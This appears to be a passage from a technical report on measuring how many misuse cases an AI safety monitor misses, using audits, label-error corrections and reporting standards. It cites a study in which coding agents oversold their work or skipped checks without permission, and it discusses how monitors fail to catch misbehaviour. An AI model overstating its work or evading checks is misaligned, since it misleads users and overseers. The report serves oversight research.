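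Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease, using a test with a true AUROC of 0.750. When doctors verified 10% of the participants, mostly those with high test results, the corrected AUROC averaged 0.758 over 2,000 simulations, so the correction removed nearly all the bias. But the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, about as wide a range as a fully verified study of 100 people would give. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

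The number of missed cases found mattered more than the total number of people verified. When 10% of participants were verified, but spread more evenly across the test results, the range narrowed to 0.677 to 0.820. When 60% were verified, but almost none from the lowest 40% of results, it was 0.552 to 0.819. An evaluator who labels thousands of flags and near-misses but few low-scoring conversations has the same problem.

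An audit of unflagged traffic must find enough missed cases to estimate recall precisely. The study of the SPECT heart scan found 32 false negatives and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the sensitivity only to 68% or 62%. An evaluator in the million-conversation example would need to label about 40,000 unflagged conversations to find 32 misses on average. The interval for recall would then run from roughly 52% to 69%.

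### The elusion test in legal document review

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large case may involve millions. Many legal teams use technology-assisted review, in which a classifier ranks the documents and reviewers read the ones it ranks highest. To check for relevant documents the classifier missed, they label a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is called elusion.

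Elusion, the share of unflagged cases that are positive, can be low even when recall is poor. The example monitor's elusion is 800 ÷ 997,600 = 0.08%, but a monitor that flagged nothing would still have an elusion of only 0.2%. Grossman and Cormack raise this objection and conclude that elusion alone conveys no useful information. It becomes useful when the evaluator multiplies it by the number of unflagged cases to estimate the missed positives, then compares that estimate with the number of positives found, as in a random audit.

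The main argument for elusion tests is that they take less work than estimating recall. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, argues that the rarer relevant documents are, the more work it takes to randomly sample enough of them to estimate recall. It also finds elusion easier to interpret. Elusion tests do save work if the aim is only to show that few relevant documents remain, but estimating recall still requires finding enough of the relevant documents that were missed.

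The main dispute is whether to sample only the discarded documents. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered each party using technology-assisted review to sample 500 documents that its reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had rejected and 2,000 that the classifier had excluded from review. An expert then labelled all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from, and the parties scaled up the counts to estimate recall.

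Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove one. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or merely duplicated documents they already had. Evaluators of monitors should likewise read the cases a monitor missed, because four trivial misses lower recall as much as four serious ones.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical case in which the extra samples lower estimated recall from 76% to 37%. Its author, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter checks. The example is extreme because 40% of the documents that reviewers rejected were relevant. If that share were 10%, as in Grossman and Cormack's illustration, recall would be 59%.

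Real reviews have shown large gaps too. The same article cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample put recall at 100%, while an expert's blind review of a random sample of all the documents put it at 64%. The classifier had not discarded any relevant documents, but human reviewers had wrongly rejected some that it had shown them.

At least one court has required the broader check. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a dispute over how Express Scripts should validate its review. According to ACEDS, the judge rejected the company's elusion-based plan on the limited record available and ordered it to follow the Broiler Chicken protocol.

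A correct flag that a human reviewer dismisses is the equivalent of a wrongly rejected document. If reviewers dismissed 300 of the example monitor's 1,200 correct flags, the monitor's recall would still be 60%, but the whole system would catch only 900 of the 2,000 positives, or 45%. An audit of the system therefore also has to sample the dismissed flags.

A targeted search can supplement the random sample. The law firm Sidley describes a case in which a sample of 2,397 discarded documents contained two relevant ones, a rate of about 0.08%. A later search of the discarded documents found 28 more. The two results are compatible, since 0.08% of a large collection can be many documents. But adding those 28 to the sample's two would invalidate the estimate of recall.

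### Published reviews of AI traffic

Several groups published large reviews of real AI traffic in 2026, but these mostly measured how often models misbehave rather than how much misbehaviour a monitor misses.

One group of researchers had Claude Opus 5 review transcripts of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and their own internal traffic. It checked for "overselling", where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", where the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

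The study is useful because the judge read ordinary sessions instead of ones another monitor had already flagged. But the researchers checked the judge's positive verdicts more thoroughly than its negative ones. While developing the instructions, they ran the judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions and spot-checked the cases it marked as severe. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, try to refute severe verdicts. These checks improve precision but can't find severe cases the judge missed. A small set of hand-labelled transcripts provided some check for missed cases, but the researchers report no recall figure.

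The true rates could therefore be higher, especially since the researchers found it hard to detect agents that misled users by leaving things out. The rates may also not apply to coding agents in general. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit rules about code review.

Even so, at a rate near 2%, a random audit would need roughly 19,000 sessions to estimate a recall of about 60% to within 5 points. That is about a tenth of the number in the million-conversation example.

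Sheahan and Carroll compared rates of misbehaviour on public conversations with rates in OpenAI's production traffic. They estimated the production rates from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. A language model graded the responses. Running a monitor on the same production conversations would turn such a study into a random audit, if the grader was accurate enough. Williams and colleagues write that simulating deployment leaves evaluators with two problems, sample size and auditing, and that auditing requires a method sensitive enough to recognise misbehaviour.

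The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

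The Next Web mentions no random sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Without one, the review shows what was in the flagged transcripts but not how much Sonnet 5 missed. Even if 100,000 randomly sampled exchanges had all been clean, there could still have been up to about 4,000 harmful ones among the 133 million, by the rule of three. For such rare and serious misuse, Anthropic would also need to sample heavily from the exchanges that a different model rated most suspicious.

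### Privacy limits

An audit can cover only traffic that the evaluator is allowed to read. If a company excludes customers who have not agreed to human review, the result applies only to the remaining customers, whose behaviour may differ. Suppose a quarter of all positives are in excluded traffic and the monitor's recall on the rest is 60%. Overall recall could be anywhere from 45%, if the monitor caught none of the excluded positives, to 70%, if it caught all of them.

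Outside evaluators have even less access, because AI companies usually cannot share private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains a million conversations from people who agreed to their release in exchange for free use of ChatGPT models. They simulated deploying newer models on about 100,000 of these conversations. Across all kinds of misbehaviour they studied, the predicted rates differed from production rates by an average factor of 3.6. This is close enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to estimate a monitor's recall on a company's traffic.

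*Clio*, a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that lets analysts explore broad patterns in private conversations without people reading them. On artificial data, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Such a system could help an evaluator divide traffic into groups before sampling, but a person or model would still have to label individual conversations to find the ones a monitor misjudged.

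Companies that delete conversations quickly can select the audit sample as traffic arrives. Dobi and colleagues point to weighted reservoir sampling, which gives each item a random key and keeps a sample of fixed size without storing all the traffic. The evaluator must still keep the selected conversations long enough to label them, and record which ones users delete before then.

### Traffic that changes between audits

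A new kind of misuse can lower recall without changing the flagged traffic. If 500 of the unflagged benign conversations in the example were instead a kind of misuse that the monitor never catches, the monitor would still raise 2,400 flags with a precision of 50%, but its recall would fall from 60% to 48%.

The next audit would probably not reveal the change. Among 5,000 labelled examples from unflagged traffic, the evaluator would expect six or seven positives instead of four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Combining twelve monthly audits would narrow the interval for recall to roughly 53% to 67% if nothing had changed, but the result would be a yearly average, which could hide a recent fall.

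Old samples are a particular problem when people start using AI for new tasks. The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and contain little of the long, tool-based work that agents now do. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, Sheahan and Carroll's prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

If the monitor changes but the traffic does not, the evaluator can reuse an old audit by running the new version on the stored conversations and keeping the original sampling weights. If the traffic has changed too, the old audit can still show whether the new version would have done better than the previous one on the old traffic, but measuring its recall on current traffic requires a new sample.

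## Correcting for mistakes by the labeller

A random audit gives the right recall, on average, only if its labels are correct. The audit of 5,000 unflagged conversations from the million-conversation example should contain about four positives. Suppose the labeller finds all four but also wrongly marks 0.1% of the benign conversations as positive. That adds about five false misses, for a total of nine. Nine in 5,000 implies about 1,800 misses among all 997,600 unflagged conversations instead of 800, so the estimated recall falls from 60% to 40%.

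A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would still give the wrong value, because the number of false misses would grow in proportion to the number of real ones.

Overlooked positives distort estimated recall less. If the labeller overlooks 20% of the positives among both flagged and unflagged conversations, estimated recall stays at 60%, although estimated precision falls from 50% to 40%. Estimated recall becomes too high when the labeller tends to overlook the same positives as the monitor, which is likely if both are similar language models. For example, if the labeller recognises 90% of the positives the monitor caught and 60% of those it missed, estimated recall is 1,080 ÷ (1,080 + 480) = 69%.

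### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct a disease rate measured with an imperfect test. It also works for labellers. Let

- θ be the true share of positives;
- m be the share that the labeller marks as positive;
- r be the labeller's recall;
- f be the labeller's false-positive rate.

The labeller correctly marks a share rθ of all cases and wrongly marks a share f(1 − θ), so

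m = rθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (r − f)θ

Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, m is 9 ÷ 5,000 = 0.18%, f is 0.1% and r is 100%. The corrected rate is 0.08%, or about 800 misses, and the estimated recall is 60% again.

This works only if the evaluator knows f precisely. Suppose an expert checks the labeller's verdicts on 2,000 random benign conversations from the unflagged traffic. On average, the labeller will have got two of them wrong, but the number in any one sample can easily differ by chance.

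| Errors found among 2,000 benign cases | Chance of this result | Estimated f | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.05% | 48% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.10% | 60% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.15% | 80% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 0.20% or more | Impossible (fewer than zero misses) |

The number of marked conversations in the audit also varies by chance, so the false misses would raise the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 400 to about 600 even if the evaluator knew f exactly.

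The expert could reread all nine marked conversations and discard those marked wrongly. If there are too many to reread, the expert can check a random sample of them and multiply the measured rate by the share marked correctly, which is the labeller's precision. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends this correction for a classifier that marks too many responses as harmful, where it removed about 16% of the measured rate. The correction doesn't account for missed positives, which were the main error of the language models that the paper tested as judges.

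The labeller may also make different errors on flagged and unflagged conversations, so the evaluator should estimate r and f separately for each group. Benign conversations that the monitor flagged tend to look suspicious. If the labeller mislabelled 5% of them, a true precision of 50% would be estimated as 52.5%.

### Pinterest's analysis of label errors

A language model labels Pinterest's daily weighted samples, and Dobi and colleagues worked out how its mistakes affect the measured share of views that go to violating content. The relative error in that share is approximately

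f/θ − (1 − r + f)

As violations become rarer, false positives can inflate the measured rate without limit relative to the true rate θ, because the labeller's false-positive rate f is divided by θ. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most a share 1 − r, where r is the labeller's recall. With a true rate of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is 90% too high, and about half of the apparent violations are false. For this labeller, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 1%, and below that the measured rate is too high.

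Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. To estimate r and f, it sends human reviewers a random subsample of each day's items, using the same probability design and weights as the main sample. Dobi and colleagues warn that a validation set collected for convenience would give the wrong values if, for example, widely viewed content is harder to label. They use most of the human labels on negatives, because f is the main source of uncertainty when violations are rare.

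Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, but it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the million-conversation example, f is more than half the measured rate. This rule would allow the uncorrected rate only if the labeller wrongly marked no more than about one benign conversation in 11,000.

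Human reviewers may not meet that standard either. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, some models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable items. Those items may be harder than ordinary traffic, but an evaluator should not assume that a human label is correct. A majority vote of three reviewers had higher recall and fewer false positives than a single reviewer in both policy areas tested.

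### A correction too uncertain to use

Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a comparison between two prompts. The neutral prompt asked a model to reconsider its answer about something invented, while the insistent prompt insisted that the thing existed and demanded a direct answer. On 300 matched pairs of responses, the automatic scorer found unsupported claims in 39.7% of responses to the neutral prompt and 51.0% of responses to the insistent one, a difference of 11.3 points. The difference was 7.0 points according to the reference labels, which came from a language model.

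Crayton estimated the scorer's r and f separately for each prompt, using that prompt's 48 responses in the balanced audit. The correction reduced the estimated difference to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The estimate was 4.3 points above the reference before the correction and 3.8 points below it afterwards, so the correction hardly improved it.

The estimate of f for the insistent prompt came from five errors on 28 negative responses. With four errors instead of five, the corrected difference would have been 5.6 points. The reference figure is also uncertain, since using a second language model gave a difference of 10.7 points.

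### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines many cheap labels with a few trusted ones and does not need separate estimates of r and f. To estimate a share of positives:

1. Run the cheap labeller on a large number of cases and calculate the share it marks as positive.
2. Have a trusted labeller label a small random sample from the same population.
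3. For each case in that sample, subtract the trusted label from the cheap one. The result is 1 for a false positive, −1 for an overlooked positive and 0 if they agree.
4. Average these differences and subtract the average from the share in step 1.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s²/n + c²/N)

where s² is the variance of the differences, n is the number of trusted labels, c² is the variance of the cheap labels and N is the number of cases in step 1. The first term usually dominates because n is much smaller than N.

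In the example, the cheap labeller could read all 997,600 unflagged conversations and mark about 1,800 of them, or 0.18%, as positive. A trusted labeller then reads a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations and finds four positives, while the cheap labeller marked nine in the same sample. The average difference is 5 ÷ 5,000 = 0.1%. Subtracting this from 0.18% leaves 0.08%, or about 800 misses.

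The answer is correct, but the cheap labels have not made it more precise. Its standard error is about 450 misses, compared with about 400 from the 5,000 trusted labels alone. The method reduces uncertainty only if the cheap and trusted labels disagree on fewer conversations than are positive. Here the cheap labeller is wrong on 0.1% of conversations, and only 0.08% are positive. A cheap labeller with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% would lower the standard error to about 190.

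A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to poor labellers. Its estimate is

trusted share + λ × (cheap share in all cases − cheap share in the trusted sample)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the cheap labels are worthless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the trusted labels alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.45, which gives a standard error of about 300, though it would be hard to estimate λ well from nine marked conversations.

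Choosing the trusted sample more carefully is usually better. Suppose the cheap labeller has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it marks about 1,720 unflagged conversations as positive. With 5,000 trusted labels, the evaluator could check all of these and a random 3,280 of the other unflagged conversations. This removes every false positive and lowers the standard error to about 160. But the other conversations still contain about 80 positives that both the monitor and the cheap labeller missed, and a random sample of 3,280 would include none of them about three-quarters of the time.

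*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses a weighted version of prediction-powered inference that allows this kind of uneven sampling. With the usual weights of one over the inclusion probability, the estimate is unbiased even if the cheap labels are poor. The best inclusion probability for a case is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that the case is positive given its cheap label. Cases that seem certain are given a minimum inclusion probability.

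### Comparing the two corrections

Recent studies of language models as judges disagree about which correction is better, mainly because they assume different things about the trusted labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the trusted cases are a random sample and the judge is imperfect. They also tested the methods on human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. Two language models judged every pair, and the researchers used human labels for a random tenth of the pairs, or about 40 to 50 per comparison. The 90% intervals had these average widths:

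| Method | Width of interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

Rogan–Gladen did badly because the judges were weak. Their r − f was between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. About half the cases were positive, and even in the paper's simulations the share of positives never fell below 10%. When positives are rare and the labeller is good, r − f is close to 1, so dividing by it barely magnifies errors. The main difficulty for both methods is then measuring the labeller's rare false positives.

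In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) defend Rogan–Gladen because it allows the trusted labels to have a different share of positives from the target population. In a simulation, they kept the target share at 50% and varied the trusted share from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but ordinary prediction-powered inference did not.

This matters for monitors because trusted sets are often enriched with positives. Suppose the trusted set contains 500 positives and 500 benign conversations, and the cheap labeller marks 50 of the positives as benign. The average difference between its labels and the trusted labels is then about −5%. Subtracting that from the measured rate of 0.17% would imply more than 50,000 misses and a recall of about 2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would avoid this error if the positives and benign cases were typical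 of their classes. Prediction-powered inference would too, if the evaluator knew each case's inclusion probability and weighted the differences accordingly.

Correction may not be worth the effort when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues estimated the accuracy of seven judges on chatbot preferences and found that, for all seven, using the human labels directly would give lower variance than using them to correct the judge.

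Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a rate is below a safety limit. For a judge with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit *a* on the true rate into a limit of *f* + (*r* − *f*)*a* on the rate the judge reports. For a limit of 0.1%, a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have to report a rate below 0.19%. The test then lowers this limit to allow for uncertainty in all three measured rates. The test is less likely than prediction-powered inference to confirm that a safe model is safe, but Feng and colleagues accept this because their method shows which errors the judge makes.

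### Convenience samples of trusted labels

Both corrections can fail if someone chooses the trusted cases for convenience. Suppose the expert in the example checks the labeller on benign conversations that staff had already escalated as suspicious, and finds a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Subtracting that from a measured rate of 0.18% gives a negative number of misses. If the expert instead checks obviously harmless conversations and finds a rate of 0.02%, the corrected recall is 43%. In both cases, the correction reintroduces the selection bias that the random audit avoided, even if all the expert's labels are correct.

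*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the average disagreement between the labeller's labels and trusted labels can correct for the labeller's mistakes only if the cases with trusted labels represent the population. When a case's chance of getting a trusted label depended on its true value, every method tested in the paper was biased, including using the trusted labels alone.

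Reusing a labeller's error rates from another model's outputs is another kind of convenience sampling. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With one shared set of error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with an r − f of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate trusted labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 and 13.7 points. Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

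A judge's errors can also depend on how long an agent's run is. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had succeeded. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

Ameur and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction in a partly simulated test with four agents, using the judge's exact average error rates. The corrected success rates were still wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time. When they audited a random sample of each agent's own runs, the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

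If the developer has already used the trusted sample to train the labeller, the correction will be too small, even if the sample is random. Song and colleagues found that the intervals also became too narrow. Tuning a judge's prompt on the trusted labels carries the same risk. Audited cases can mislead in a similar way once they enter the monitor's training data.

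## Choosing a correction and reporting the result

The right correction depends on how the labelled cases were chosen and whether the evaluator can collect new labels. The table compares six approaches on the million-conversation example, where the true precision is 50% and the true recall is 60%. Figures after ± are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Method | What it needs | What it corrects | What it leaves wrong | Result in the example |
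|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw figures (800 keyword positives, 800 random benign cases) | Labels of any kind | Nothing | All effects of the selection rule | Precision 99.9%, recall 90% |
| Base-rate adjustment (same test set) | Recall, false-positive rate and true base rate | The share of positives | Positives or benign cases unlike those in real traffic | Precision 60%, recall 90% |
| Reweighting (5,000 labels, 1,000 of them near the threshold) | Logged inclusion probabilities, all above zero | Uneven selection of any kind | Large random error if a few cases carry most of the weight | Precision 50% ± 24, recall 60% ± 29 |
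| Random audit | New random labels for flagged and unflagged cases | Selection bias | Large random error in recall when positives are rare | Precision 50% ± 5, recall 60% ± 24 |
| Audit split by score | The same, plus a second model's ranking | Selection bias and some of the random error | Random error from misses that the second model ranks low | Precision 50% ± 5, recall 60% ± 14 |
| Cheap labeller with trusted checks | Cheap labels for all unflagged traffic, plus trusted labels | Selection bias and the cheap labeller's mistakes | Random error from positives that both the monitor and the cheap labeller miss | Precision 50% ± 5, recall 60% ± 9 |

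The three designs with a precision margin of 5 points all use 400 careful labels on flagged conversations and 5,000 on unflagged ones. Their recall margins differ only because the evaluator distributes the 5,000 labels differently among the unflagged conversations. All six methods assume that the careful labels are correct.

To get from the uncertainty in the number of misses to the uncertainty in recall, the evaluator can use a formula from Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. They validate algorithms that search health records by checking every patient the algorithm marked and a random sample of the rest. With TP for the positives caught and FN for the estimated misses,

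standard error of recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)² × standard error of FN

In the random audit, a standard error of 400 misses becomes 12 points of recall, or a margin of 24.

A symmetric margin is only a rough guide, because recall cannot exceed 100%. Tang and colleagues calculate the interval on a log-odds scale, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. For an audit that finds four misses among 5,000 unflagged conversations, the log-odds interval is 36% to 80%, close to the 37% to 85% from an exact calculation. If the audit finds no misses, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the evaluator has to use the rule of three instead.

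The smaller margins also depend on favourable assumptions. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, sampling more heavily from high-risk groups reduced the error when those groups contained most of the misses, but helped little when the risk scores were poor. They suggest labelling a random pilot sample first to check whether the high-risk groups do contain most of the misses. This will seldom work for a rare behaviour, because a small pilot may contain no misses.

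The cheap labeller in the table finds 90% of the positives that the monitor missed. If it found only half of them, the margin would be about 20 points instead of 9.

### A sequence of decisions

1. Is the question about ordinary traffic or about a determined attacker? For an attacker, run a stress test and report the result for each kind of attack. No correction will turn that result into a rate for ordinary traffic.
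2. Does the decision depend only on precision? If so, label a few hundred randomly chosen flags and stop.
3. Do the labelled cases come from the target population? If a red team or a language model wrote them, go to the last question.
4. Did anyone log the inclusion probabilities, or can the evaluator rebuild them from the sampling code and the original scores? If not, go to the last question.
5. Did every case have a chance of selection? If so, reweight, and check the effective sample size for the positives. If not, keep the labels for the part of the traffic they cover and go to the last question for the rest.
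6. Can the evaluator get new random labels? If so, run a random audit, and split it by score if a second model can rank likely misses near the top. If not, report bounds.

An evaluator who has only an enriched test set can adjust for the base rate as a stopgap to get a rough estimate of precision. The adjustment never changes the estimate of recall.

Old labels can still be useful when the selection rule excluded part of the traffic. Suppose a team has labelled all 5,000 conversations near the monitor's threshold and nothing else, so it knows exactly that the monitor flagged 250 of the 500 positives there. If the team now labels 400 of the 1,400 flagged conversations elsewhere and 5,000 of the unflagged ones, its margin of error for recall is about 19 points. A new audit of the same size that ignored the old labels would have a margin of 24 points.

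### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a company has labelled all 2,400 flagged conversations, found 1,200 positives, and can't label anything else. Anywhere from none to all of the other 997,600 conversations could be positives, so recall is between 0.12% (1,200 ÷ 998,800) and 100%.

This range requires no assumption except that the labels are correct, but it is too wide to base any decision on. To narrow it, the company has to assume something about the conversations it did not label.

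| Assumed limit on how often unflagged conversations are positive | Most misses possible | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 997,600 | 0.12% to 100% |
| As often as flagged ones (50%) | 498,800 | 0.24% to 100% |
| One hundredth as often (0.5%) | 4,988 | 19% to 100% |
| One 500th as often (0.1%) | 998 | 55% to 100% |
| One 1,000th as often (0.05%) | 499 | 71% to 100% |

In the example, flagged conversations are about 620 times as likely to be positive as unflagged ones. A company that assumed a factor of at least 1,000 would report a recall between 71% and 100%, which excludes the true value of 60%, and it could not detect the mistake from its 2,400 labels. The company therefore has to state the assumption next to the range, so that readers can reject it.

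A weak assumption sometimes narrows the limits enough to support a conclusion. In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2020) studied the early months of COVID-19, when few people got tested. He assumed that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as uninfected people, and that the test detected 70% to 95% of infections. These assumptions were enough to put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of influenza by mid-April 2020. But the equivalent assumption for the monitor, that unflagged conversations are positive no more often than flagged ones, only raises the lower limit from 0.12% to 0.24%. Half of the flagged conversations are positive, so up to half of the unflagged ones could be too.

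Other evidence can narrow the range from either side. If users have reported 50 misses, recall is at most 96%. If a separate study of the same traffic puts the base rate between 0.15% and 0.3%, there are 1,500 to 3,000 positives, so recall is between 40% and 80%. The study must use the same definition of a positive.

Cases that someone picked by browsing can still provide bounds on accuracy. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes a method for studies in which having the disease itself affected whether doctors chose to verify a patient. The result depends on how many times more likely doctors were to verify a patient with the disease than one without it. Researchers seldom know this ratio, so they try a range of values and report the resulting range for sensitivity.

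Suppose staff pick 1,000 of the monitor's unflagged conversations because they look interesting, and find eight positives. If staff were no more likely to pick a given positive than a given benign conversation, the monitor missed about 8,000 positives and its recall is 13%. If they were ten times as likely to pick a positive, recall is 60%, and at 20 times it is 75%. A company that is confident only that this ratio lies between 1 and 20 should report recall as 13% to 75%, or use a wider range to allow for chance variation in the number of positives found.

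An evaluator can also start from a conclusion and calculate what would overturn it. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, studied credit scores at an Australian bank. The bank could observe defaults only among applicants who had received loans. They calculated how much the other applicants would have to differ from these before an apparent gap in the score's accuracy between income groups disappeared, and called this the "breakdown" level. For the example monitor, the claim that recall is at least 50% fails if more than one in about 830 unflagged conversations is positive. A reader may find this threshold easier to judge than a range of recall figures.

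### What to report

A report on a monitor's accuracy should state:

- the target population and its dates, including the unit it counts (such as a turn or a conversation) and any traffic it excludes;
- the selection rule, the inclusion probabilities if they exist, and how many cases the evaluator dropped because labellers disagreed;
- the counts behind each rate;
- an interval for each rate, and any assumption it depends on;
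- who or what labelled the cases, how often that labeller makes mistakes, and whether it could see the monitor's verdict;
- the version of the monitor, including its underlying model, prompt and threshold;
- whether anyone had used the test cases to train the monitor, set its threshold or adjust the labeller's prompt.

The counts are the most useful thing to report because readers can use them to redo the calculation. For the random audit, six numbers are enough: 200 positives among 400 labelled conversations sampled from 2,400 flagged ones, and 4 positives among 5,000 labelled conversations sampled from 997,600 unflagged ones.

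Reporting recall separately for blatant and subtle positives also helps, because readers can then calculate overall recall for a different mix. EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with the target condition*, part of a guide to reporting medical studies, similarly asks researchers to state how severe the disease was among the patients who had it.

Evaluators should report stress-test results in a separate table and never average them with estimates for real traffic. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 positives from a random sample of traffic and 150 of 500 red-team attacks. Pooled recall is 35%. If the red team had stopped after 100 attacks and the monitor had caught 30 of them, pooled recall would be 45%, though the monitor would be no better. Readers also need to know who wrote the attacks, what the attackers knew about the monitor, and whether its developer had already seen similar attacks.

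An announcement based on the keyword test set might read:

> Our monitor catches 90% of misuse with 99.9% precision.

Both figures are correct for that test set, but the sentence implies that they describe real traffic. The same data support a more modest sentence:

> In traffic from June 2026, version 3 of the monitor flagged 720 of the 800 positives that a keyword search had found; its recall on other positives is unknown.

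After a random audit, the company could write:

> In a random audit of traffic from June 2026, version 3 of the monitor had an estimated recall of 60% (95% interval 37% to 85%) and an estimated precision of 50% (45% to 55%).

### Whether reporting standards ask for these items

The closest match is a medical standard, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). It lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report, including where, when and how researchers found the patients.

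Standards for AI evaluations mostly concern what a model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, does not cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results.

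| Item | STARD 2015 | STREAM checklist | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and dates | Yes | No | No |
| Selection rule | Yes | No | Only a representative sample for checking automated graders and scanners |
| Counts behind each rate | Yes | Only the number of test items | Only that evaluators keep full logs |
| Intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labeller | Yes, including whether it knew the test's result | Yes, including any comparison with other graders | Yes, with a check against human labels |
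| Version tested | Yes, in enough detail to replicate the test | Yes | Yes |
| Use of test cases for tuning | Partly: whether researchers fixed the cut-off in advance | No | Yes |

The two AI standards leave out most of what a reader needs to detect selection bias. This is understandable for capability tests, where the questions are often the same for every model and do not come from traffic. But the International Network also discusses language models that scan transcripts for cheating, and these are monitors. It recommends checking them against human labels on a representative sample, without explaining how to do this when the behaviour is rare and such a sample would contain few cases of it.

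The guide's advice on tuning is more useful. It tells evaluators to keep the cases they use for adjustments separate from those they use for the final result, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% of cases for the final test. With 369 positives, that would leave 74 to 111 for the test and widen the margin of error for a recall of 60% from 5 points to between 9 and 11. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of a set usually matters more.

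*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts medicine's STARD guideline to AI by adding or modifying 18 items. Researchers who follow its checklist report the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and whether the data match the distribution of the disease expected among the intended patients. An honest answer to that last item would reveal an enriched test set.

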